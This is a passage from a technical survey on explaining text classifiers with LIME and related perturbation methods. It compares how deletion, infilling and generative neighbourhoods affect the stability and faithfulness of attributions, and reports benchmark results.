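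Here $\mu_0$ is the prior estimate, $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from the $n$ new samples and $w$ is the weight of each sample. The settings $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ represent confidence in the prior and in the samples, respectively. If $\lambda/\alpha=200$ and $w=1$, the prior gets half the weight in the combined estimate with 200 samples and 4% with 5,000. Zhao and colleagues designed the method for small samples because explaining one image took about 20 seconds with only 100 samples.

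Researchers tested a method that adds a prior to LIME by repeating explanations 200 times on house-price data. Agreement between runs improved when the prior contained real information, such as the average explanation of similar houses. Without such information, the method was indistinguishable from LIME. They found the same pattern on images but did not report tests on text. A prior for text would be harder to obtain, since a word that counts against one film may count in favour of another.

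The gain in agreement is partly automatic, because the prior is the same in every run and giving it more weight makes the runs agree more. In one experiment, agreement was lowest with a moderate number of samples and higher with fewer, because the prior then dominated. A method that ignored the model and always returned the prior would be perfectly stable. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that with a bad prior, their method could produce explanations that are "consistently and robustly bad". They reply that a prior is evidence, and that it is unwise to discard evidence without good reason. That is a fair defence of using priors, but it doesn't justify judging them by agreement between runs.

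DLIME, which Zafar and Khan proposed in 2019 for tabular data, removes the randomness. It groups the model's training examples into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the input and fits the surrogate to the examples in that cluster, so the same input always gets the same explanation. Visani and colleagues point out that the fit may be poor where there are few training examples nearby. Zhou and colleagues add that the method needs access to the training data, which outsiders do not have for commercial language models. With text, the nearest training reviews would be natural inputs for the model, but most of their words would differ from those in the original, so they would show little about what each original word contributed.

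### When a repeatable explanation is wrong

All these remedies bring LIME closer to a fixed answer, but none checks whether that answer describes the model. For the earlier model that scores "good" as +1 and "not good" as −1, any two large default runs on a text of 20 distinct words will give "good" a mildly negative coefficient. More samples only make the user more certain of that coefficient, which doesn't show that "good" scores +1 without "not". They also make the user more certain of a coefficient that reflects a model's odd response to UNKWORDZ, since that response is just as repeatable.

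Leave-one-out doesn't sample randomly, so it gives the same result on every run if the model's outputs are fixed, but it still misses words that can substitute for each other. LIME with a tiny bandwidth is also stable, but only because all its coefficients are zero.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If two seeds give clearly different coefficients, the sample is too small for the intended conclusions. If the coefficients agree, sampling error is probably small, but the explanation may still mislead because of the neighbourhood, the replacement for missing words or the linear form of the surrogate.

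Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial tabular data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different linear rule, based on three of the eight features, determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In three of the six regions, LIME mostly chose the features that divided the data into regions and largely missed the ones that determined the label locally. For one of these three points, LIME picked out the three locally important features when Zhang and colleagues made it draw its samples from a range ten times narrower. The forest had evidently learned that those features mattered there, so the 100 runs with the default range largely missed them because of how LIME sampled, not because the forest had learned a different rule from the one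 that generated the data.

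## Trials of replacing deleted words with predicted ones, and how they are scored

Deleting words can leave broken sentences, so *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) and *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) proposed filling the gaps with other words. In both methods, BERT suggests words for a gap, and the explanation uses the classifier's average output over the suggestions. This is usually called input marginalisation, after the statistical term for averaging over the possible values of a variable. Both methods replace one word at a time, so they are variants of leave-one-out rather than of LIME.

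To show why deleted words should be replaced, Harbecke and Alt imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece" as positive. Deleting almost any word makes the sentence ungrammatical and lowers the score, so almost every word looks important. Deleting words from a negative review changes nothing, so no word looks important. Kim and colleagues give a milder example from a real classifier, which rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." as positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, while replacing it with "a" gave 0.977.

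### Averaging over likely substitutes

Let $x_{-i}$ be the text with a gap at position $i$, and let $q(w\mid x_{-i})$ be the language model's probability that word $w$ belongs there. The average output is

$$\bar f_i=\sum_{w}q(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w),$$

where $f(x_{-i},w)$ is the classifier's output with $w$ in the gap. Suppose a classifier calls "The plot was dull" negative with probability 0.95, and the language model suggests three words to follow "The plot was". All the numbers are invented:

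| Word in the gap | Language model's probability | Classifier's output for "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| brilliant | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| dull | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.190 |

The products add up to 0.48. Harbecke and Alt subtract this from the original output, which gives "dull" an attribution of 0.47. Kim and colleagues compare log odds, $\log_2(p/(1-p))$, which gives 4.36. Because the original word is one of the candidates, a word the language model can easily guess is partly compared with itself.

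Substitution and deletion can give different answers without either being wrong, because substitution measures the effect of the new words as well as the loss of the old one. Harbecke and Alt explain why a RoBERTa-based classifier rated the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. Deletion gave "forced" little relevance because the rest of the review is negative enough without it. Their substitution method gave it high relevance. BERT's predicted replacements included "cold", which kept the probability of "negative" at about 1, but also "warm" and "beautiful", which overrode "condescending" and lowered the probability to below 0.001.

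It also needs many more model queries than deletion. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so Kim and colleagues average only over tokens with a probability above 0.00001. This leaves 791 per position on average, and the attributions are almost identical to those from the full vocabulary (correlation 0.9999). A 20-token sentence still needs about 16,000 queries, compared with 21 for leave-one-out.

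The explanation also depends on the model that predicts the replacement words. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, so that its predictions improved, the attribution of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321, even though the classifier was the same.

### Why a deletion score favours deletion

Harbecke and Alt showed that their explanations differed from those made by deleting words, with average correlations from 0.25 to 0.60 across three tasks, but they did not try to prove that their explanations were better. Kim and colleagues used a variant of the deletion curve to try to prove that replacing words gives better explanations than deleting them.

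To draw a deletion curve, one removes words in the order that an explanation ranks them and records the probability of the predicted class after each removal. If the explanation found the words that matter, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are close relatives. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, define them as

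$$\text{comprehensiveness}=f(x)-f(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=f(x)-f(r),$$

where $r$ is the set of top-ranked words, $x\setminus r$ is the text without them and $f(r)$ is the output for those words alone. For methods that give every word a score, they average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

LIME had better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than attention weights or gradients on all five datasets where DeYoung and colleagues used a BERT-based classifier. On e-SNLI, its comprehensiveness was 0.44, against 0.18 for gradients and 0.08 for a random ranking. However, LIME finds important words by removing words, and both measures also check them by removing words.

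A small invented example shows why this matters. A classifier like the one that Harbecke and Alt imagine rates "It is a masterpiece" as positive with probability 0.95. Two of the words behave as follows, and the others matter less:

| Word | Output after deleting it | Average output after replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| is | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| masterpiece | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Leave-one-out ranks "is" first, and input marginalisation ranks "masterpiece" first. Each method scores better than the other on the test that uses its own kind of edit, where a lower output is better. Deleting the top word lowers the output to 0.30 for leave-one-out and 0.40 for input marginalisation, while replacing it gives 0.94 for leave-one-out and 0.55 for input marginalisation.

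Leave-one-out ranks first the word whose deletion lowers the output most, so no other method can beat it on the first step of a curve that deletes words. Input marginalisation has the same advantage when words are replaced, because it ranks first the word whose replacement lowers the output most on average. Later steps remove several words together, so the advantage is no longer guaranteed. But the curves in these studies stop after 20% of the tokens, which is only four steps for a 20-token sentence.

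In their test, Kim and colleagues replaced the top words with BERT's suggestions rather than deleting them, because deletion produces unfamiliar text. On 700 film-review sentences, input marginalisation scored 0.497, compared with 0.517 for replacing words with [UNK] and 0.528 for replacing them with padding. They did not test leave-one-out with plain deletion.

### Testing the methods on both curves

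In their re-test, Pham and colleagues added plain deletion and scored every method on both curves. They averaged over BERT's ten likeliest words, which keeps the cost down. Lower scores are better:

| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Padding | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, words replaced | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
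| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |

Input marginalisation ranked first when the test replaced words but last when it deleted them. Plain deletion ranked first in both deletion tests. The same two methods ranked first on SST-2 when RoBERTa supplied the substitutes instead of BERT. The earlier result was therefore reproducible, but it was not a reason to prefer input marginalisation.

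The ten-word shortcut is a small weakness of the re-test. Its attributions had an average correlation of only 0.72 with those from Kim and colleagues' version, although the two versions scored similarly on both curves.

### Retraining after the words are gone

Pham and colleagues then used tests that do not run the original classifier on damaged text. The first was ROAR (remove and retrain), which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced for images. ROAR removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. The new model has learned from incomplete inputs, so low accuracy suggests that the removed features contained real information.

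Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform colour. An existing image classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the existing classifier's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input.

However, ROAR tests a new model, which may use different evidence from the one being explained. If two words carry the same information, removing one may not lower the new model's accuracy, even if the original model relied on that word.

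For SST-2, Pham and colleagues trained five classifiers in each condition and also tried a version of ROAR that replaces words with BERT's suggestions. Accuracy on intact text was 92.6%. Lower figures mean a better explanation:

| Top-ranked words removed | Leave-one-out | Input marginalisation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 74.6% | 76.2% | 89.2% |
| 20%, deleted | 68.9% | 70.1% | 87.8% |
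| 30%, deleted | 67.9% | 66.5% | 85.6% |
| 10%, replaced | 76.8% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| 20%, replaced | 72.0% | 71.6% | 88.2% |
| 30%, replaced | 67.6% | 67.7% | 85.2% |

Both methods clearly beat random selection, but they differ little from each other. The only statistically significant difference favours leave-one-out, with 10% of the words deleted (p = 0.037). This is weak evidence, because six independent comparisons between equally good methods would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

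### Human highlights and random weights

Leave-one-out also agreed better with the words human annotators marked. Its average Jaccard index with their highlights was 0.28 on SST, against 0.24 for input marginalisation. On the long MultiRC texts, leave-one-out scored 0.09 and input marginalisation 0.04. On e-SNLI, the gap was small for words marked by at least two annotators (0.34 against 0.33) and larger for words marked by all three (0.34 against 0.28).

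This measures plausibility, though, and may not indicate faithfulness. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compared the two for three language models on e-SNLI and found correlations below 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, the study could have missed a weak correlation, but probably not one above 0.14.

The final check in the re-test randomises the model's weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper, proposed this check because the weights contain what a model has learned, so an explanation that ignores them cannot help debug the model. Pham and colleagues randomised only the final layer of their classifiers. On SST-2, 71% of leave-one-out's attributions changed sign, compared with 62% for input marginalisation. On e-SNLI, the figures were 56% and 50%.

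This test can expose a method that ignores the model, but passing it shows little, because even an explanation made of fresh random numbers would change every time and so pass. The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that two gradient-based methods both passed on image tasks designed to control for this, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

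### Words that are too easy to guess

Pham and colleagues trace input marginalisation's weak response to the weights to its treatment of predictable words. If $q_i$ is the language model's probability for the original word, and $\bar f_i^{\,\text{other}}$ is the average output over all the other candidates, the attribution can be rewritten as

$$f(x)-\bar f_i=(1-q_i)\left(f(x)-\bar f_i^{\,\text{other}}\right).$$

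The second factor is the effect of changing the word. The first factor, which depends only on the language model, shrinks that effect. For "dull" in the invented example, $q_i$ was 0.20, so the method kept 80% of the effect.

In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997. The word's attribution therefore cannot exceed 0.0003, even if the classifier depends only on that word. The limits for "air" and "balloons" are 0.012 and 0.037. The attributions of all three words stayed close to zero each time Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer.

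Such words are common. BERT's first guess was the original word for 49% of tokens in SST, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, and its average confidence in these correct guesses was 81% to 86%. Pham and colleagues conclude that such words typically cannot score above 0.19. That limit applies to differences in probability, for which "hot" could score no more than 0.02. The limit is looser for log odds, where a word with $q_i=0.81$ could still score up to 3.7 if the classifier's original output was 0.98.

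The near-zero attribution is defensible if the scores measure the value of the information that a word adds, as Harbecke and Alt interpret them, because "hot" adds almost nothing once the reader has seen "air balloons". But the attribution doesn't show whether the classifier relies on "hot", since it would be near zero whether the classifier looked only for that word or ignored it.

Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the shrinkage, but Pham and colleagues noted that it brings back the original problem. In "hot air balloons", the most likely alternative to "hot" is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001, and "compressed air balloons" is also unlike the training data.

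### Filling the gaps in LIME's samples

LIME's samples have many gaps, so there is more damage to repair. Pham and colleagues tested this by having BERT fill every gap with its likeliest word before the classifier saw the text. They used 1,000 samples per explanation, a fifth of LIME's default. One version used ordinary BERT and another used BERT trained further on SST-2. The accuracies after retraining were:

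| Top-ranked words removed | LIME | LIME with BERT | LIME with further-trained BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, deleted | 75.5% | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| 20%, deleted | 75.3% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| 30%, deleted | 77.5% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| 10%, replaced | 78.1% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| 20%, replaced | 73.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| 30%, replaced | 70.6% | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Both infilled versions beat ordinary LIME in every row and in three more tests where the further-trained BERT supplied the replacements. The gain was usually a few points.

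The largest gap may be misleading. With ordinary LIME, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 77.5% when the share of deleted words grew from 20% to 30%, although removing more evidence should not help a classifier. The new classifiers may have learned from which words were left. For example, if LIME removes the positive words from positive reviews, the remaining negative words could become a sign of a positive review.

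Infilling did not bring the explanations closer to human highlights. On SST, the Jaccard index was 0.319 for ordinary LIME, 0.317 with BERT and 0.313 with the further-trained BERT. Infilling also did not make LIME clearly better than leave-one-out. Ordinary LIME did worse than leave-one-out in all six retraining tests they share, while LIME with ordinary BERT did better in three and worse in three.

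Infilling probably helped LIME but not leave-one-out because of the number of missing words. Deleting a single token barely lowers the classifiers' accuracy, and replacing it instead preserved only 1.3 points of accuracy on SST, so there was little to gain. BERT also often restored the missing word, which hid that word's effect. LIME's samples remove about half the words, which does far more damage and leaves BERT less context to guess the originals from.

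Infilling still distorts LIME's coefficients. When BERT restores a deleted word, the mask vector records it as missing anyway. If a classifier adds up word scores and BERT restores a word in 30% of the samples where it was deleted, LIME gives that word only about 70% of its true coefficient. The remaining words also affect what BERT fills in. If keeping "dull" leads BERT to fill other gaps with negative words, LIME adds their effect to the coefficient for "dull".

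BERT's predictions are also less reliable when so many words are missing. This may be why predicted words did worse than [MASK] when Hase and colleagues compared replacements.

### Random words of the same part of speech

Replacing a verb with another verb, or an adjective with another adjective, keeps the sentence's structure and takes less computation. The original Anchors paper proposed this, with words of similar meaning more likely to be chosen. The Anchors software can also use BERT to fill the gaps. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) reports that using BERT is ten times slower than masking, even on short texts, does not significantly improve the explanations, and still produces many meaningless sentences.

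Their own method, FRED, replaces words with random ones of the same part of speech but the opposite sentiment. It might turn "poor drinks, decent food, great service" into "great drinks decent view slow service". FRED changes each word with a probability of one half and makes about 3,000 altered texts. A word's score is the model's average output over all of these texts minus its average over those in which that word was changed.

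Lopardo and colleagues choose replacements with the opposite sentiment because swapping "great" for "amazing" would hide the word's effect. But swapping "great" for "awful" adds evidence for the other label, so the score measures the effect of reversing the word, which is usually larger than the effect of removing it. The method also needs a suitable collection of words and a way to label their sentiment, and it is unclear what the opposite of a word would be in a task such as topic classification.

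FRED also has a version that replaces words with UNK, which allows a direct comparison with part-of-speech substitution. On a deletion curve for RoBERTa, where lower is better, the UNK version scored 0.146 on restaurant reviews and 0.204 on film reviews, while part-of-speech substitution scored 0.198 and 0.328. However, the test also replaced the top-ranked words with UNK, so it has the same bias as the deletion tests of leave-one-out. On a random forest that detects hate speech, part-of-speech substitution did slightly better, scoring 0.149 against 0.156 for the UNK version. These results do not show whether more natural substitutes give more faithful explanations.

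### Attempts to correct the scores

Researchers still rely on these tests. In 2026, *DMDIntel* scored its attributions by blanking out the top-ranked words, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* counted how often the predicted label changed when the top-ranked words were missing. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaced whole sentences of a prompt with end-of-sequence tokens and reported that its method scored best in all 40 tests on two datasets. This result is informative only if those tokens have no effect of their own on the models' output.

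*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) measured sufficiency both by removing the words outside the rationale and by masking them, and found no difference between the two for models with different kinds of pretraining. But both edits leave gaps in the text, so filling the gaps with predicted words could still give a different result.

*Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the best and worst possible scores on a deletion curve depend on the model. A classifier that relies on one word can lose all its confidence at the first deletion, while one that spreads its evidence over ten words cannot, however good the explanation is. The paper proposes a normalised score that can be compared across models but takes a lot of computation.

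Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct a "soft" version of sufficiency, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution. If one method gives three words scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and another gives them the squares of those scores, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, both rank the words identically. But the first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second 0.9, which gives the first an unfair advantage. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes the average number of kept words equal. Here, taking square roots of the second set would make the two methods tie. The correction still replaces the missing words with vectors of zeros, which may be unfamiliar to the model.

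Researchers can also address the problem of unfamiliar text by training the model on incomplete text, as in masked fine-tuning, or by making the test inputs more natural. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the Guide Labs paper on Steerling-8B, defines an attribution as faithful only if it correctly predicts the effects of edits and the model was trained on edits of that kind. By this definition, masking tests cannot establish faithfulness for a model trained without masking. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, take the second approach for models that generate text, using fluent altered versions of the input instead of leaving gaps.

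Basu and Chakraborty object that a test with extra training evaluates a different model from the one in use. They leave the model unchanged and compare each explanation with chance. They keep the 20% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, remove the rest and measure how much of the original prediction remains. They then do the same with 50 random sets of the same size and report how often the explanation's tokens preserve more of the prediction. They run the whole test twice, once deleting the other tokens and once replacing them with random tokens from other texts.

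Deletion and replacement can lead researchers to opposite conclusions. On e-SNLI, explanations based on attention weights from a Llama 3.2 model beat random sets 86% of the time with deletion but only 43% with replacement. For a Qwen 2.5 model on the same task, the rate was about 77% with both. Across 28 combinations of model and dataset, switching between deletion and replacement moved five across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as the minimum for positive evidence. Deletion usually gave higher rates than replacement on short texts and lower ones on long film reviews.

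The comparison with chance also helps identify explanations that score well only because removing anything does damage. In a separate test on the steps of written reasoning, one explanation had a comprehensiveness of 0.86 but beat random choices only 20% of the time. On ordinary text, 18 of 56 explanations, most of them based on gradients, did worse than chance when words were deleted. Basu and Chakraborty did not test LIME.

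Comparison with random sets corrects for the average damage that an edit does, but editing some words damages a sentence more than editing others. An explanation that ranks such words highly could beat random sets even if those words matter little to the prediction of the intact text. The replacement version is not natural text either. In one example, it turns "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" into "gorgeous a seductive an".

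## Trials of neighbourhoods written by generative models

Infilling fills each gap in a text without changing the surrounding words. Several other methods have a generative model write or rewrite the neighbouring texts, then fit a surrogate to the classifier's outputs for them. Unlike LIME's neighbours, these texts can contain words that are not in the original.

Very short texts are another reason to try this, because a two-word phrase has only four masks. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, compared LIME with their own generative method on such phrases, using a neural network trained on Yelp restaurant reviews. In the table, a positive weight supports the label that the network chose:

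| Phrase | Label | LIME | XPROAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| great food. | Positive | great 0.70, food −0.24 | great 0.69, food 0.05 |
| amazing food. | Positive | amazing 0.70, food −0.24 | amazing 0.64, food −0.01 |
| bad food. | Negative | bad 0.04, food −0.02 | bad 0.43, food 0.02 |
| horrible food. | Negative | horrible 0.04, food −0.02 | horrible 0.45, food 0.02 |

The network predicted all four labels with at least 99% confidence, yet LIME gave "bad" and "horrible" almost no weight. Cai and colleagues suggest that LIME had too few neighbours, but the weights point to another cause. Suppose the network is certain of the label whenever a text contains any of the four adjectives, but gives "food." alone a 0.94 probability of being negative and an empty text a 0.96 probability. A default LIME run would then return exactly the weights in the table for all four phrases. Deleting "bad" barely changes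 the output because the network still classifies the remaining text as negative.

If so, LIME described the effect of deletion correctly. XPROAX gave "bad" a weight of 0.43 because it compared the phrase with generated texts that the network rates positive, where the adjective matters a great deal. LIME measures the effect of removing a word, while XPROAX identifies what separates a text from similar texts with the other label.

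### What a good sampler needs

*POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2026) names three properties that a sampler, the part of LIME that produces the perturbations, should have. Distribution alignment means that altered copies of a normal input also look like normal inputs. Diversity means that the copies vary in many directions and reach other classes. Locality means that they stay close to the original. A sampler that returned the original unchanged would have perfect alignment and locality but no diversity. Diversity can also conflict with locality because reaching another class often takes a large change.

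Ademi and colleagues tested their samplers only on images, using celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset and a classifier that predicts hair colour. To measure alignment, they computed how unusual each altered portrait looked compared with the training data. Unaltered portraits scored 413 and portraits altered by a diffusion model scored 415. Portraits with some segments blacked out scored 717, making them more unusual than unrelated pictures from another dataset, which scored 640. The black segments also pushed the classifier towards the answer "black hair", much as a badly chosen mask token can add evidence to a text.

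Generated images have a different weakness, which is that the generator changes features together if it has learned that they occur together. If every blond celebrity in the training data had blue eyes, POMELO would alter hair and eyes at the same time and mark both as relevant, even for a classifier that used only hair. Ademi and colleagues accept that their method explains "the model and the underlying data distribution together", and see this as a way to find accidental correlations in the data. But it is a drawback for someone who wants to know which of two correlated features the model uses. Generated sentences can cause the same confusion, because words in natural text are also correlated.

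### Sampling from a space of texts

The first generative methods for text used autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses a text into a vector, and a decoder, which generates a text from a vector. If similar texts have nearby vectors, one can produce neighbours by slightly changing the original's vector and decoding the result. This roughly imitates the small changes possible with numerical data, but the decoder still generates whole words, so a small change to the vector may change no words or several at once.

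Lampridis, State and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, describe a method of this kind called xspells. It samples random points around the original text's vector, decodes them into texts, and trains a decision tree to predict the classifier's labels from the vectors. Because the tree works on vectors, it gives no attributions for words. The user sees generated texts with the same label as the original, others with a different label, and the most frequent words in each group. On three datasets, Lampridis and colleagues report that xspells explanations score better than LIME's on several measures and are similarly stable.

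Random sampling can stray far from the original, however. When Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi ran xspells on the review "fries are n't worth coming back", its neighbours included "dave is excellent" and "all else s". XPROAX tries to stay closer. It starts from the 25 nearest real reviews with the opposite label and moves between pairs of them in small steps:

$$z=(1-t)\,z_p+t\,z_q,\qquad 0\le t\le 1,$$

where $z_p$ and $z_q$ are the vectors of the two reviews. It then moves from the points with the opposite label towards the original, keeps the closest texts that still have that label, and repeats the process from there. Finally, it fits a linear surrogate to the words in the generated texts and weights each text by the distance between its vector and the original's.

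The surrogate includes words that appear only in the neighbours, which can be informative. A random forest had labelled the review about fries positive. LIME and XPROAX both attributed this to "worth", but XPROAX also gave a strong negative weight to "not", which the review doesn't contain. Replacing "n't" with "not" reversed the label. The forest could handle negation written as "not" but missed it when written as "n't", and LIME could not have revealed this by deleting words.

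### Editing real reviews

XPROAX's explanations depend on an autoencoder, a neural network that nobody fully understands. Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation by Probability-Based Editing*, ran XPROAX with two autoencoders that had the same structure but different training objectives. They then edited each text as the explanation suggested and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. It fell by 0.57 with the autoencoder that XPROAX normally uses, but by between 0.27 and 0.33 with the other at every size they tried, which was less than the 0.34 for LIME. For the review "stay the hell away from this book", the weaker autoencoder produced neighbours such as "where s the new wave".

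Their alternative, XPROB, needs no neural generator. It takes the 80 real reviews with the opposite label that are closest to the original, and inserts words from the original into them one at a time. To place a word $w$ between the words at positions $i$ and $j$ of a review, replacing anything in between, it looks for the positions that maximise

$$\frac{P(w\mid\text{word before})\;P(w\mid\text{word after})}{e^{\,j-i}}.$$

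XPROB estimates the probabilities by counting how often words occur next to each other in 20,000 reviews, and the denominator makes it less likely to replace long stretches of text. Anyone can trace how it made a given neighbour. But it checks only adjacent words, so its neighbours are not always good English. From "the desserts were very bland", XPROB made the natural "the desserts were very good", but also "desserts were the very bland".

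On two BERT classifiers, one for Amazon reviews and one for Yelp reviews, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Surrogate's $R^2$ (Amazon, Yelp) | Fall in confidence (Amazon, Yelp) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.2 |
| xspells | Not applicable | 0.10, 0.23 | 12 |
| XPROAX | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.58, 0.77 | 9 |
| XPROB | 0.83, 0.78 | 0.58, 0.76 | 1 |

Each $R^2$ measures how well the surrogate fits its own method's neighbourhood. A higher value may mean only that the neighbourhood was easier to fit, so it does not show that the surrogate describes the classifier better near the original input.

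The falls in confidence favour the generative methods because the test deletes words that support the label and inserts words that oppose it. XPROAX and XPROB can suggest inserting "terrible" into a positive review, while LIME can suggest only words already in the review. Both papers acknowledge this advantage. The 2021 paper included a partial check, which deleted up to three random words and inserted a random word with strong opposite sentiment. On a neural network for Yelp reviews, this lowered confidence by only 0.14, compared with 0.56 for LIME and 0.83 for XPROAX, so XPROAX's suggestions were much better than random ones. Per edit, LIME lowered confidence slightly more than XPROAX on that network (0.35 against 0.30), but XPROAX did better on the other three classifiers.

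Cai and colleagues also checked whether similar texts get similar explanations, by putting the same adjective and noun into five sentence templates. Across 200 such sets, the adjective's attribution varied by 25% of its average size for LIME, 34% for XPROAX and 15% for XPROB. The 2021 paper had called XPROAX more stable than LIME after comparing a handful of hand-picked phrases, and for adjectives the larger test found the opposite. (Both tests concern edited inputs, not agreement between seeds.)

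### Natural text or isolated changes

Large language models write far better sentences than these autoencoders. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate the neighbourhood, guided by the classifier so that the neighbours cover all its classes. The neighbours may use words that are not in the original, and the method also returns the edits that would most influence the prediction. Angiulli and colleagues report richer explanations and better counterfactual texts than LIME's. An earlier paper by the same team, *Large Language Models-Based Local Explanations of Text Classifiers* (2025), reports that the approach beat well-known competitors on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Both measures should favour methods that remove words, so this result is more impressive than a good score on a test built around fluent rewriting.

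Fluency has a cost, which a single sentence can show. Take "The acting is not bad at all", and suppose we want to know how much "not" matters to a sentiment classifier:

| Kind of neighbour | Example | What differs from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The acting is bad at all | The negation, and the grammar breaks |
| Strict infilling of "not" | The acting is never bad at all | Almost nothing |
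| Infilling of "not" and "at all" | The acting is really bad this time | The negation and two other words |
| Free paraphrase | The performances are poor | The opinion and nearly every word |

Free paraphrase produces the most natural text, but it changes so much that a different output could have many causes. Suppose the language model replaces "acting" with "performances" in exactly those paraphrases that drop "not". The two words then have identical columns of ones and zeros in the surrogate's data, so ridge regression divides the effect equally between them. If dropping "not" lowers the positive score by 0.8, "not" and "acting" each get 0.4, even though replacing "acting" made no difference.

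Strict infilling avoids this confusion by keeping every other word in place, but those words limit what can go in the gap. "At all" needs a negative word before it, so the only fluent replacements for "not" are words such as "never" and "hardly", which keep the negation. The method then either produces broken English or leaves the effect of "not" untested. Replacing "at all" as well fixes the grammar, and the surrogate can still separate the effects of "not" and "at all" if other samples replace "at all" while keeping "not".

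A middle course is to hold concepts fixed instead of words. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* prompts a language model to change one concept in a text while leaving related concepts alone. In a restaurant review, the model could change the opinion of the food but not of the service. The paper reports that this works very well but takes a lot of computation, and it offers a less demanding method that matches existing texts. However, these methods estimate the effect of a concept, so they don't show which words the classifier responded to.

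### How LIME-LLM fills the gaps

Mihaila and colleagues designed LIME-LLM to keep the text natural while still isolating the effect of individual words. For each mask vector, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment) writes one text, in which it must keep the words marked 1 unchanged and replace those marked 0. Mihaila and colleagues criticise LLiMe for paraphrasing without such limits.

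LIME-LLM uses only 20 samples per explanation, divided equally between two strategies. In neutral infilling, the language model chooses replacements that should preserve the classifier's label, such as "music" for "acting" in the sentence above. In boundary infilling, it chooses replacements that should push the classifier towards another label, such as "good" for "bad". Masking for boundary infilling therefore prioritises words with a high "prior attribution", such as strong sentiment words. The prompt also forbids synonyms for these words, because the language model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" and leave the label unchanged.

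Each sample's weight is the average of two similarities to the original:

$$\pi(x_i)=\tfrac12\left(\cos_{\text{words}}(x,x_i)+\cos_{\text{embedding}}(x,x_i)\right).$$

The first term compares which words the texts contain, and the second compares their sentence embeddings. The weighting has no bandwidth, and the weights fall slowly as the texts diverge. If a sentence has ten distinct words, replacing five gives a word similarity of 0.5. With an embedding similarity of 0.7, the weight would still be 0.6.

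Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 sentences, 50 from each of three datasets. SST-2 contains film reviews, HateXplain contains social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal, and CoLA contains sentences labelled grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. They used only sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly, and left out normal posts and acceptable sentences, reasoning that users mostly need explanations of why a classifier flagged something.

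They scored each explanation by comparing its attributions with words that people had highlighted. Their main measure was the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word gets a higher attribution than a randomly chosen unhighlighted one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
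| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

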